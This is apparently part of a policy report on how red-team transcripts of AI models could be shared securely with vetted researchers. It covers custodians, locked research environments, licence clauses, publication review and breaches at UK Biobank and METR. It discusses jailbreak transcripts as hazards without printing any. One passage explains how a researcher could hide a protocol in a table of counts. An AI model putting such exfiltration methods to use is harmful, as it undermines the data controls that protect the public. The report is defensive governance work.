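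Critics reply that a company can control how people read its transcripts without choosing the readers. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access to only the necessary files, and supervised reading rooms. These precautions work equally well no matter who approved the reader. Critics also doubt that companies' security concerns are always sincere. According to Weller, online platforms told the EU that researchers would be careless with platform data, while regularly selling the same data to customers. Dr Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of algorithms, said that companies "have continually asked us to trust" their data on risk.

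A company can also bias the result without anyone being dishonest. Suppose half of all qualified researchers would dispute one of its scores. If a neutral body picks four at random, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will dispute it (1 − 0.5⁴). A company that knows the researchers' views can reduce that chance to almost zero by choosing four who agree with its methods.

The critics have the better argument on who should make the final decision. The company should be able to propose security conditions and object to a particular person, for example because they work for a competitor. But it should have to support either with evidence, and someone else should decide. The EU system works roughly this way, although its regulators can compel a company to share data. A voluntary scheme has no such power, so a company that dislikes a decision could stop supplying transcripts. To make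 that harder, the company could commit in advance to depositing the transcripts behind every system card for a fixed number of years.

### Four possible custodians

| Custodian | Independence | Expertise | Security | Money | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Poor, since it is judging its own critics | Best on its own models | Strong, and no copies have to leave | Ample | Fast when it wants to be |
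| University centre | Good, unless AI companies fund it | Good on research methods, patchy on weapons | Varies | Short-term grants | Moderate, with delays over contracts |
| Government institute | Good towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Strong, and may include staff with security clearance | Strong | Public budget | Often slow |
| Independent nonprofit | Depends on its funders and its need for access | Strong, but in a small team | Varies | Donations or fees | Probably fast |

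These judgements are rough, and a particular organisation could do much better or worse. A university centre would suit the licensed tier, as the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's long record with forum data suggests, but few could afford to protect transcripts that help people make weapons. A government institute could protect them, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow might not welcome embarrassing research, and its intelligence agencies might prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret. A nonprofit evaluator would have the right skills but, like METR, might depend on AI companies' goodwill.

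The custodian and the body that approves the licensees can be separate. Under the EU rules, a company can run the secure environment that holds the data while the regulator decides who may enter. An AI company or government institute could likewise store the most dangerous transcripts while an independent board chooses the licensees. The transcripts would then have the best security, and the approval decisions would be much more independent.

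One model is the Pathogen Data Board, a rule-making body that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biology. Congress would create it, and it would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and local committees would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Congress would also pay for a secure computing platform, and user fees would help pay to run it.

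The case for a separate board is that it should be neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. Bloomfield and colleagues think regulators such as the NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, leave too much oversight to bodies that are not objective about the risks. An AI company that decides who may check its tests has an even more direct conflict of interest.

A board for transcripts would need some changes. Deadlines are a good idea, but if the board misses one, the applicant shouldn't automatically get access to the locked environment. The application could instead go straight to the appeal panel. Companies could fund the board under a fixed formula, so that none of them could cut its budget after an unwelcome decision.

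Finding members would be harder. Outside experts who advise EU regulators on applications must declare that they have no financial or personal ties to the company or the applicants. Permanently barring anyone with such ties would exclude many people who understand both AI and biological weapons, so members should probably step aside only from cases that involve their own ties. The Pathogen Data Board is still a proposal, so nobody knows whether it would be faster or fairer than the NIH's committees.

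### Who is shut out

Rules that require an affiliation exclude some people who could use transcripts well. A journalist can't become a vetted researcher in the EU without joining a research organisation. The legal definition covers other non-profit research organisations as well as academic institutions, although Weller describes the scheme as open only to academic institutions. AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests as a non-profit research organisation, asking Google how often people still visit websites after seeing its AI summaries. Other nonprofits have an easier route, but it covers only data that anyone can already see on the platform, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

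Independent researchers have a similar problem. Someone who finds jailbreaks as a hobby may understand a transcript better than most professors, but has no employer to answer for a leak. A university or nonprofit could sponsor such people and sign the agreement with them. Sponsorship would work less well for journalists, because a licence would restrict what they could print. They could instead ask a licensee to check a specific claim, such as whether a company had counted partial refusals as safe.

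Scholars at poorer institutions may qualify for access but be unable to afford the security. FASEB, a coalition of 20 American scientific societies, warns in its *Response to Request for Information on Draft NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (2026) that the NIH's new draft rules would particularly burden institutions with less money or experience. Moving the data to a secure cloud doesn't necessarily solve this. Learned and colleagues were initially told that analysing just under 900 cancer samples on one hospital's platform could cost more than $50,000, though they later agreed a lower price. A custodian could waive its fees for such applicants and pay for their computing time.

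Scholars in distrusted countries may be unable to apply. American rules restrict sharing sensitive personal data with six "countries of concern", including China and Russia, and FASEB expects that many independent repositories could not meet the NIH's draft requirements on such sharing. The EU lets researchers based elsewhere apply. A ban by country reduces the risk that a foreign government will demand a licensee's files, but it also excludes people who could judge jailbreaks in Chinese or Russian. Where the law allows, a custodian could consider these applicants individually for the licensed tier and be much stricter about the locked environment. It should also accept documents in more than two languages, which might have prevented one of the Dutch team's five failures.

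## Choosing between download, remote search and a locked environment

Once someone has approved a licensee, the custodian has to decide how that person will get at the transcripts. There are four main ways to do it:

| Method | What the researcher can do | What can leak | Cost | Who is put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy to keep | Anything, with any software | The whole collection | Low for the custodian, but licensees pay for their own security | People who can't set up or secure the files |
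| Remote search | Find, read and count transcripts | Whatever the search returns, and anything a bug exposes | Building and defending a website | People who want to run their own programs |
| Trusted research environment | Run their own code on the data | Approved results, and whatever a reader remembers | Secure computing, and staff to check outputs | People with small budgets or unusual software |
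| Reading on the custodian's premises | Read what the custodian provides and question its staff | Notes and memories | Travel, supervision and staff time | People who live far away |

### Copies and search tools

Licensees who download the transcripts can combine them with other data and repeat the analysis years later. Downloads cost the custodian little, but it can't see what licensees do with the files or make sure they delete them.

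Keeping data on a cloud platform doesn't help much if people can download it. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, had such a platform. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how someone removed participants' data from the platform and listed it for sale, in breach of the agreement that the researchers and their institutions had signed. According to The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, three Chinese research institutions with legitimate access had broken their agreements, and the data had already leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Alibaba removed the listings before anyone bought the data.

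UK Biobank suspended access while it introduced a strict limit on the size of exported files, as Digital Health reported in *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. A size limit makes sense for genetic data, which takes up a lot of space, but it would hardly protect transcripts, because a 16-megabyte file can hold more than two million words of plain text.

A search website is safer if it shows transcripts on screen without the download button that Cambridge's PostCog has. The custodian can also limit how many transcripts each person opens a day. With a limit of 50, someone would need 48 days to copy a collection of 2,400, and the custodian would have a good chance of noticing.

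A search tool can expose data it was never meant to search. In May 2026, a bug in METR's public website for viewing transcripts made unpublished test data accessible. That database should have contained nothing sensitive, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive model outputs. According to METR (2026), an independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR had taken the faulty part of the site offline for a few days during an attack on its systems, then restored it without noticing the bug.

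METR now runs its public websites on systems separate from its internal ones. A custodian should likewise keep its search server separate from its internal systems and store only licensed-tier transcripts on it, so that a bug in the server cannot expose more sensitive material.

### One analysis in OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is a trusted research environment for the records of family doctors in England. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), it covers 58 million patient records, which stay in the data centres of the two companies that supply the doctors' software. By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used it for more than 200 projects (OpenSAFELY, 2026).

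Suppose an approved researcher wants to know whether people with asthma collected fewer inhalers during the pandemic. The Bennett Institute (2025) describes a process that would go like this:

1. The researcher writes the code on an ordinary computer and tests it on randomly generated dummy records.
2. They put the code on GitHub, log in to OpenSAFELY's jobs website and submit it.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the code on the real records. The researcher never opens a patient's record, and a public log shows who ran what and when.
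4. The researcher views the resulting tables and graphs in Airlock, a tool inside the secure environment.
5. If they want to use a table in a paper, they request its release, explaining what it shows and what they have done to protect patients.
6. Two trained checkers each mark the file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. OpenSAFELY releases it once both approve.

If the checkers have concerns, the researcher must explain the file, withdraw it or rerun the analysis with stronger protections, according to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025).

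The checks are fairly quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests from July 2021 to October 2022. Checkers answered 49% of them within two days and 91% within seven. Some of those answers asked for changes, so release could take longer. In a sample of 75 requests, about 95% of reviews took under half an hour. If two checkers each spent half an hour on a request, 40 requests a month would take 40 hours of staff time.

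The price is more likely to put people off. NHS England has charged £25,000 per project since February 2026, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). A funded team can afford that, but most doctoral students can't. The first round of applications for research on subjects other than COVID-19 also closed on April 30, so anyone who missed that deadline had to wait.

Working in more than one environment is harder still. *The challenges of replication* describes an attempt to repeat a regional study of health records in a national database. Differences between the data and between the two secure environments slowed the work, even though the researchers had the original study's definitions and methods. If every AI company built its own environment, researchers comparing two companies' transcripts would have the same problem. The paper recommends a single application for environments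 that allow joint analysis. AI custodians could also agree on a common file format.

### Counting and reading

OpenSAFELY works partly because its researchers rarely need to read text. The records in *Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England*, for example, contained coded diagnoses, medicines and measurements but no free text. Red-team transcripts lack this advantage because they are almost entirely free text.

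Researchers could answer some questions about transcripts with code alone, such as how many attempts testers made before they succeeded, or how often a long answer followed a refusal. They could develop the code on transcripts from the public tier, which are in the same format, and submit it to run on the restricted ones. But a person has to read a reply to judge whether it deserved a 3 or a 5.

A locked environment for transcripts should let licensees run code on the whole collection but open only the transcripts their project needs. A licensee studying scams, for example, would have no reason to open a biology transcript.

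Licensees can remember whatever they read. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* forbids researchers to describe unreleased results to anyone, copy them onto paper or let someone look over their shoulder. These rules depend mostly on researchers' honesty. For health statistics, relying on honesty carries little risk, since a remembered figure seldom harms a patient. But if a transcript is dangerous because it supplies one missing step in a laboratory protocol, a licensee can remember everything that makes it dangerous.

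### Why transcript outputs are harder to check

OpenSAFELY's checkers don't need to know much about asthma to spot a number small enough to identify a patient. OpenSAFELY asks researchers to request the table behind a graph instead of the graph, because a table is easier to check.

Checkers could clear a table of refusal rates just as easily. Other outputs from transcripts would take more work:

| Output | What the checkers would have to find out |
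|---|---|
| A count of refusals | Whether a small number identifies a tester |
| A quoted reply | Whether it would help someone cause harm, which may take a specialist |
| An example prompt | Whether it still works on any company's current model |
| A model trained on the transcripts | Whether anyone could get it to repeat them, or use it to cause harm |

If a paper quoted 20 replies and two specialists each spent 15 minutes on every quotation, the check would take 10 hours.

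A trained model is the hardest output to check, because nobody can read its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to see whether they contain a protocol. Bloomfield and colleagues would ban researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. This would be a loss for safety research, since a model trained to spot jailbreaks is one of the most useful things someone could make from the transcripts. The custodian could keep the model inside the environment and let other companies send it a limited amount of text to classify.

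Even a table of counts is easy to clear for release only if the researcher is honest. A dishonest researcher could replace each letter of a protocol with a number from 1 to 26 and label the column "number of attempts". OpenSAFELY allows tables of up to 5,000 rows, so one column could hold about 1,000 five-letter words. Rounding every count to the nearest five, which OpenSAFELY suggests for another purpose, would not prevent this, because the researcher could encode the letters as multiples of five. The checkers would have to read the program that made the table and refuse any table much larger than the research question requires.

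Bloomfield and colleagues suggest releasing only statistics and vetted summaries that nobody could act on. This is too strict as a general rule for transcripts, because a researcher who thinks a company graded a reply wrongly could not show anyone the reply. The researcher could at least publish the transcript's reference number, so that other licensees could open the transcript in the environment and judge for themselves.

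Output checking also gives the checkers some power to block criticism. They should work for the custodian rather than the AI company, and reject outputs only for hazards on a published list. *The challenges of replication* similarly recommends that secure environments define which outputs they allow and how researchers can appeal.

### Reading on the premises

The custodian can avoid building any of this by inviting licensees to read in a supervised room at its offices.

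METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much visiting investigators depend on their host. The two sides had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. The investigators used a model to read the transcripts, and its safeguards against hacking got in the way until OpenAI switched them off for the investigation, a change METR describes as crucial. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A less cooperative host could have kept to the agreement and still left the investigators unable to finish.

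A locked environment that researchers must visit in person suits a few specialists with a narrow question, but it is a poor way to serve hundreds of academics, many of whom could not afford the flights.

### Which technical controls work

Bloomfield and colleagues propose about ten technical controls for hazardous biological data, but do not test them. Some are already routine elsewhere:

| Control | How a custodian could use it | Status | Main weakness |
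|---|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | Record who opened each transcript | Proven for tracing who did what | They help mostly after a leak |
| Rate limits | Cap how many transcripts a person opens each day | Proven against bulk copying | One transcript may be enough |
| Decoy records | Plant a fake transcript that sets off an alarm when someone opens it | Common in cybersecurity, a proposal for this data | They can distort research |
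| Watermarks | Give each licensee a slightly different copy | A proposal | Editing can remove them |
| Confidential computing | Analyse data in protected hardware that even administrators can't look into | The hardware exists, but its use here is a proposal | It doesn't restrain someone who is allowed to read the data |

OpenSAFELY has the best working example of an audit log. Its jobs website lists every request to run code on real patient data, and by June 2026 the request numbers had passed 26,000. A public log would also make it harder for the custodian to give a favoured researcher secret access.

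A theft from METR shows the value of limits on use. In March 2026, attackers stole its key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR had no way to cap spending on that key, and it overlooked the surge because its own tests use large amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. Bloomfield and colleagues warn of the same difficulty with software that looks for suspicious behaviour, which raises false alarms unless the custodian knows what normal use looks like.

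Decoys could distort research results. Suppose 24 of 2,400 transcripts show a particular failure. If the custodian added 24 decoys showing the same failure, the apparent rate would rise from 1% to about 2%. The custodian could correct this by rerunning each final analysis without the decoys.

Watermarks are less promising for text. A custodian who wrote two versions of the wording in nine places could make 512 different copies, enough for each of Cambridge's 473 scholars. But a leaker could paraphrase the transcript, or compare copies with another licensee and remove the differences. Changing the wording would also damage the evidence, because someone checking a reply needs its exact words. Marking the formatting would be better, although those marks are even easier to remove.

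Confidential computing would help if an AI company did not trust the custodian's staff. However, Bloomfield and colleagues say the hardware is not widely available to academics, and that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible. Charnock and colleagues add that some of these systems require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

In Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme, logs and rate limits start at the lowest restricted level. Confidential computing and the more sophisticated decoys, which are the least proven controls, appear only at the top two levels, where the data is most dangerous. They are reasonable additions to a locked environment, but a custodian shouldn't relax any other restriction because of them.

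### How METR protects what it receives

If the custodian sends out copies, the transcripts are only as safe as the licensee's systems. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes what a careful recipient does.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its replies. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to colleagues who know which model it is. Staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and only approved programs can run on METR's computers. Software monitors the activity logs and escalates any alert that is unresolved for 12 hours.

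Many of the precautions concern ordinary carelessness. New staff practise answering awkward questions about confidential work. METR also warns them about calendar entries shown on screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on prediction markets with inside knowledge. Even denying that METR has access to one model can reveal information, because people can then draw conclusions when it declines to answer about another.

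These measures helped METR get a SOC 2 Type I certification. A Type I audit assesses the design of an organisation's controls at a single point in time, so it is weak evidence that the controls will work over the following year.

Both of METR's near-misses happened within three months of it publishing the account. In the March incident, attackers stole a key that a researcher had put on a personal server. The server ran an app written largely by AI, and the app's login check had silently failed. The attackers got no sensitive data because the researcher had no access to any, which is a good argument for limiting what each person can reach. The bug in May shows a limit of this approach, because restricting access by category doesn't help when someone puts a file in the wrong category.

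METR has since hired a head of security and plans to add a full-time engineer. Few university departments could hire such staff for one dataset. A custodian could reasonably ask a department to use approved devices, name everyone with access and keep logs. If a transcript needs much more protection than that, the custodian should not send it.

### A method for each tier

| Tier | Delivery |
|---|---|
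| Public | Open download |
| Licensed | Remote search, with a copy for projects that need one |
| Locked environment | Trusted research environment |
| Not shared | Reading on the premises, for the responsible government body only |

Remote search should be the default for licensed transcripts because many projects only need to find and read examples. Researchers who want to train a classifier or run software that the search website doesn't offer could ask for a copy and show that their institution can secure it. This default would reduce the number of unused copies, which seem to be common at Cambridge.

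A trusted research environment may be too expensive for one company's collection. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, only 550 belonged in the locked environment. At 15 minutes each, one person could read them all in about 138 hours, or three and a half working weeks. A custodian with so few could start with a supervised room and a computer that has no internet connection. That might no longer be enough if researchers abroad applied regularly, or if the collection held agent transcripts that run to millions of tokens, since nobody could read 550 of those without software. Several companies could then share the cost of one environment.

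## The agreement, its clauses, and what a leak would cost

Licensees sign an agreement before they open a transcript, whether they download it or read it on the custodian's computer. The draft agreement below is for the licensed tier. Its last column compares each clause with the terms Cambridge researchers have described for ExtremeBB.

| Clause | What the licensee agrees to do | Compared with the forum licence |
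|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Use the transcripts only for the approved project. Try a jailbreak only on a model you run yourself, or with the developer's permission. | Changed. Cambridge limits use to research but has no rule about trying things out. |
| Named users | Let only the people on the list open the transcripts, each with their own login. Get approval before adding anyone. | Changed. Cambridge asks licensees to tell it who has access. |
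| Ethics and law | Get ethics approval if the transcripts could identify anyone, and obey local law. | Carried over, though Cambridge requires approval for every project. |
| Credit | Acknowledge the custodian and tell it about every paper. | Carried over. |
| Storage | Encrypt any copy and keep it on devices the institution manages. Never put transcripts in a public code repository or a public chatbot. | New. |
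| Models | Treat a model trained on the transcripts like the transcripts themselves until the custodian clears it. | Changed. Cambridge forbids publishing a model only if someone could extract the data from it. |
| Quotation | Quote no usable instructions and no jailbreak that still works. Cite those transcripts by reference number. | Changed. Cambridge researchers advise short quotations, to protect the people who wrote the posts. |
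| New hazards | If a transcript seems too dangerous for its tier, tell the custodian within one working day and nobody else until it replies. | New. |
| Publication | Publish the results, after giving the custodian a limited time to check them for hazards. | Changed. Cambridge requires publication, with no review beforehand. |
| Deletion | Delete every copy when the project ends, or within two working days of a recall, and have the institution confirm it. | New. |
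| Audit | Report once a year, and let the custodian inspect logs and devices. | New. |
| Breach | Report a suspected leak within 24 hours, and accept suspension while the custodian investigates. | Changed. A leak already breaches the Cambridge licence, but its published terms set no deadline or penalty. |

The institution should sign because it controls the computers and has the most to lose. Each named user should sign too, so that nobody can claim they didn't know the rules. Vu and colleagues report that Cambridge consulted legal academics, university lawyers and outside counsel so that it could share ExtremeBB in several countries. A custodian of transcripts would need similar help to turn this draft into a contract.

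The clause on new hazards matters because a licensee may be the first specialist to read a transcript closely. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, six dangerous ones got past both screens, and a licensee would quite likely be the one to find them. In return for the licensee's silence, the custodian should agree that the licensee may warn the company whose model is affected if the custodian hasn't replied within five working days. An honest report should never count as a breach, even if the licensee found the problem by opening a transcript outside the project.

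### Training and publishing models

Under the Cambridge terms, a licensee who trains a model must judge whether anyone could extract the data from it. NIH has a stricter rule for genetic data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access data, and the model's parameters, as derivatives of that data. Researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved the use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, although they can ask to renew the project. They also may not put the data into a public AI tool.

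NIH introduced these rules to apply until it could issue fuller guidance. Two months later it published a *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), which asked how to prevent leaks from shared models while encouraging innovation.

The main advantage of the NIH rule is that nobody has to prove a model is safe to share, which is hard to do. Suppose a licensee gives a model the opening lines of 300 transcripts and it completes none of them. The true completion rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval), or 24 transcripts in a collection of 2,400. An attacker might also find a better way to prompt the model. UK Biobank (2026) sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on its health records into reproducing them.

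But the NIH rule doesn't fit transcripts well. It is designed to stop a model from disclosing its training data, whereas a model trained on jailbreaks could write new ones without repeating a word of the originals. And if licensees had to delete every model at the end of a project, they would lose the classifiers that other companies could use to spot harmful requests. The clause should therefore depend on what the model does:

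| Model | During the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Labels text as harmful or safe | Named users only | The licensee may keep and share it once the custodian clears it |
| Writes text | Named users, and other licensees approved for the same transcripts | The licensee deletes it, unless the custodian clears it or renews the project |
| Attacks other models | Inside the locked environment only | The licensee deletes it or hands it to the custodian |

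Before clearing a model, the custodian should test whether it repeats transcripts and whether training has made it more harmful. For the second test, the custodian could send the same 500 harmful requests to the trained model and to the model the licensee started from. If the original helps with 20 and the trained version with 60, the custodian should refuse to clear it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers using a secure environment could also be required to agree to particular safeguards before they take a model out.

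If a classifier turns out to have memorised some text, the custodian can keep the classifier on its own servers, as it would one trained in the locked environment.

The clause also needs to cover imitation transcripts. Otherwise a licensee could use a restricted model to generate thousands of realistic transcripts, train a second model on those, and argue that the second model was never trained on the originals. The restrictions should end if the custodian later makes all the underlying transcripts public.

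### The duty to publish and the right to review

The forum licence's duty to publish is worth keeping for transcripts. There it has the added benefit that a licensee who finds a company's safety score too generous can't quietly drop the paper in exchange for a job or a grant.

The custodian has a good reason to read the paper before publication, because the researcher may not know that a quoted prompt still works on another company's model, or that a list of failed laboratory steps would save a specialist months of work. UK Biobank compares its researchers' papers with the projects it approved, mainly through their annual and final reports. A check after publication can reveal that a researcher went beyond the approved project, but it would come too late to stop a jailbreak that still works from spreading.

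However, a reviewer can do a lot of damage just by being slow. If a paper shows that a model's tests were badly designed and the company replaces the model six months later, a six-month review makes the paper much less useful. An open-ended right to review would also come close to the written approval that OpenAI requires from its testers. The review therefore needs limits on both time and grounds:

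1. The custodian has 20 working days to object to a draft, or 30 if it needs an outside specialist.
2. It can ask for a cut only if a passage contains usable instructions for serious harm, a jailbreak that works on a deployed model, personal data, test questions still in use, or transcript text that reveals a trade secret.
3. It has to name the ground in writing and propose the smallest change that would solve the problem.
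4. A cut for a live jailbreak ends when the company fixes its model, or after 90 days, a common deadline for disclosing software flaws. An independent panel can extend it if publication would still be dangerous.
5. The licensee can appeal any other cut to the same panel, which has ten working days to decide. The passage stays out in the meantime, but the licensee can publish the rest.
6. If the custodian misses its deadline, the licensee can publish everything except word-for-word passages from the transcripts.

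Neither embarrassment nor disagreement with the researcher's methods is a ground for a cut. The company can comment on the draft within the same 20 days, but only the custodian can request a cut. The custodian should be most suspicious of trade-secret claims, since a company could use them to remove the evidence and leave only the conclusion. The custodian should accept these claims only for specific text, never for a count or a rate.

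Suppose a company reports that its model gives harmful replies to 2% of requests, but a licensee rereads the transcripts and puts the rate at 6%. The licensee's draft includes a prompt that still gets harmful replies from the model. The custodian can delay publication of the prompt for 90 days, but it can't stop the licensee from publishing the 6% figure.

The slowest route, with a specialist and an appeal, takes 40 working days, or about eight weeks. This is inconvenient for licensees with conference deadlines, so licensees should be allowed to send peer reviewers a version without the transcript passages while the custodian reads the full one. The 20-day limit is a guess at how long a careful review takes. A custodian could publish how often it asks for cuts and how long its reviews take, then shorten the limit if most finish early.

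Some results will be too dangerous to publish at all, such as a general method for defeating every current model's safeguards. The licensee could then meet the duty by publishing a short notice that the paper exists and depositing the full text with the custodian, where other licensees could read it under suitable controls. UK Biobank already requires researchers to return their results so that others can use them. A licensee whose project fails should also deposit a page or two about it, which might save the next person from repeating it.

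### What happened after real breaches

| Breach | How it came to light | What sanctions followed | Whether anyone recovered the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook data passed to Cambridge Analytica | Press reports in 2015, then a former employee in 2018 | Facebook banned those involved. Regulators fined Facebook £500,000 in Britain and $5 billion in the United States, the latter for wider privacy failures too. | Never confirmed. The recipients had promised in writing to delete it. |
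| UK Biobank data on code-sharing websites | Searches by UK Biobank, and an investigation by *The Guardian* | UK Biobank sent at least 80 legal takedown notices. | Websites removed files, but other people could already have copied them. |
| UK Biobank data offered for sale in April 2026 | An anonymous tip | UK Biobank banned the institutions and closed its research platform to everyone. | Two hospitals said that the data was gone, which UK Biobank can't verify. |

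Facebook's rules for app developers barred Aleksandr Kogan from passing data from his quiz app to Cambridge Analytica. When *The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that a presidential campaign was using the data, Facebook removed the app and asked for and received written confirmation that the recipients had deleted it. But in March 2018 a former Cambridge Analytica employee, Christopher Wylie, went to the press, and *The New York Times* reported that it had seen some of the data. Cambridge Analytica closed within weeks. Facebook, which had handed out the data, paid the largest fines, so a custodian can't assume that a contract will shift the blame to the licensee.

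The comparison is imperfect because Facebook gave app developers such data with very little vetting, whereas UK Biobank had checked its institutions and researchers, and the institutions had signed a standard contract.

Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some UK Biobank researchers accidentally uploaded participants' data along with theirs. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) describes these accidents as repeated. The storage clause forbids such uploads, but a researcher who doesn't notice the data in a folder can breach it without knowing. A program that checks each upload for transcript text would probably help more than the clause.

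On April 14, 2026, a researcher who asked to remain anonymous told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. Staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered consultancy or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer participants' records. Staff checked samples from the listings against UK Biobank's own systems to find out which research project each came from.

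In two of the three cases, the hospital said that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's login. One outsider was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. UK Biobank had a list of approved users, but that didn't stop them from sharing passwords. The agreement for transcripts should make lending a login a breach by both the lender and the borrower, and the custodian should require a second login step, such as a physical key.

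The third case is unresolved. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital later obtained from the seller matched a project led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned Chao-Yang and a partner hospital during its investigation, and said it might revisit the ban. That is a reasonable response to an uncertain case. A custodian should be able to suspend a licensee on suspicion, but it should set a date for deciding whether to make the ban permanent, and require proof to do so.

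The investigation also found that the deletion clause had worked badly. About 1,500 institutions could download data before UK Biobank moved most research to its own platform in 2024. Despite reminders, about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their contracts ended. The contract already allowed audits. UK Biobank's board now wants a risk-based audit, and *UKB-RAP*, a UK Biobank notice to researchers, limits access to those who have met their obligations on deletion, training and annual reports. This restriction gives institutions a much better reason to reply than another reminder would, unless they no longer need the data.

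The agreement for transcripts could also copy some of UK Biobank's routine checks. Institutions confirm each year that everyone with access is on the list, and staff compare each paper's listed authors with the registered researchers. These checks take little effort and should catch honest mistakes, but someone who sells data is unlikely to appear as an author.

The breach affected many people who had not caused it. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers to say that the platform had closed. The closure ended analyses that were still running and threatened some students' thesis deadlines. UK Biobank planned to reopen the platform in phases from September, at first without letting anyone download results. Checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is buying an automated system. By May 22, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers it could contact had confirmed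 that they were withdrawing. A custodian of transcripts would have far fewer contributors. If it held equal numbers of transcripts from five AI companies and one company withdrew after a leak, the custodian could lose a fifth of its collection.

### The chance of a leak

Suppose that each person with a copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, and that people leak independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ a year:

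| People with copies | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 49 | 4.8% | 38.8% |
| 473 | 37.7% | 99.1% |

Vu and colleagues counted 49 licensees of ExtremeBB, and 473 scholars are now covered by agreements for all of Cambridge's datasets.

UK Biobank's experience suggests that the assumed 0.1% is reasonable. Rocher and Morley report that more than 22,000 researchers have used the data. If the 80 takedown notices each concerned a different researcher, and each researcher had access for three years (the length of a standard contract), the yearly rate was 80 ÷ (22,000 × 3), or about 0.12%. The real rate could be lower if a few people were responsible for many of the notices, or higher if UK Biobank missed some of the files.

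Cambridge can probably accept these odds for old forum posts, which have mostly been public for years, even though a leak could expose some users. Cutting the number of licensees from 473 to ten would also make the Centre's data far less useful.

The risk is different for rare technical instructions. If a leaked protocol had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people (both figures are invented), the first leak would cause ten deaths on average. Giving copies to 49 people for ten years, with a 0.388 chance of at least one leak, would then cause about four deaths on average (10 × 0.388). The same 49 people could instead read the protocol in a locked environment, where they would have no file to lose on a laptop, though they could still remember what they read. It is hard to think of research that would justify giving them copies.

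Better vetting is unlikely to solve the problem. To keep the ten-year chance of a leak below 1% with 49 people, each person's yearly chance of leaking would have to be about 0.002%, or one in 49,000. No custodian could show that its licensees were this careful. Even ten years without a single leak among all 473 Cambridge scholars would be consistent with a rate of 0.06% per person a year, about 30 times too high.

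The sum also holds only if leaks are independent, which they aren't. Vu and colleagues' 49 licensees belonged to 12 institutions. If each institution kept a single copy on a server with a 0.1% yearly chance of a break-in, and nothing else could go wrong, the chance of a leak would be 1.2% a year instead of 4.8%, because there would be 12 servers to break into rather than 49.

Usually, though, licensees have shared weaknesses as well as individual ones. Suppose they all use the same program to read the transcripts, and it has a 1% yearly chance of exposing them. The total yearly chance of a leak is then 5.7% with 49 people and 2.0% with ten, and the custodian can't get it below 1% by removing more people. Licensees can also face the same temptation. The three UK Biobank listings appeared on the same marketplace, so people at separate hospitals may have responded to the same demand. A custodian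 that treats each person's chance of leaking as independent would miss these shared risks.

### What a contract can deter

A contract mostly deters people who expect to get caught. The independent expert who reviewed the UK Biobank case found that monitoring had flagged none of the listings, and that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip.

If a student could sell a dataset for £5,000 and had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed £50,000 to make the sale unprofitable on average. Few students could pay that, and the student may not have signed anything. Prosecution is a more serious threat. Britain's data protection regulator is investigating whether anyone committed a crime in the UK Biobank case, but it may struggle to reach a suspect in another country. A careless researcher isn't thinking about penalties, and losing access to a database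 won't deter someone who wants a protocol in order to kill people.

Institutions are easier to deter because they have more to lose. UK Biobank banned the entire Second Xiangya Hospital, including researchers who had nothing to do with the sale. This is harsh, but a university that could lose access for every department has a strong reason to train its students and manage their devices. Fines may be less practical, because many public universities in the United States can't legally promise to cover another party's losses.

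Penalties should also be lighter for people who report a leak than for people who hide one. If the penalties are the same, people will hide leaks, and the custodian will lose the few hours in which it might have got a file taken down.

| What happened | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Accidental leak, reported within 24 hours | Retraining, then access resumes |
| Accidental leak, concealed | Five-year ban for whoever hid it, and suspension of the institution until it passes an audit |
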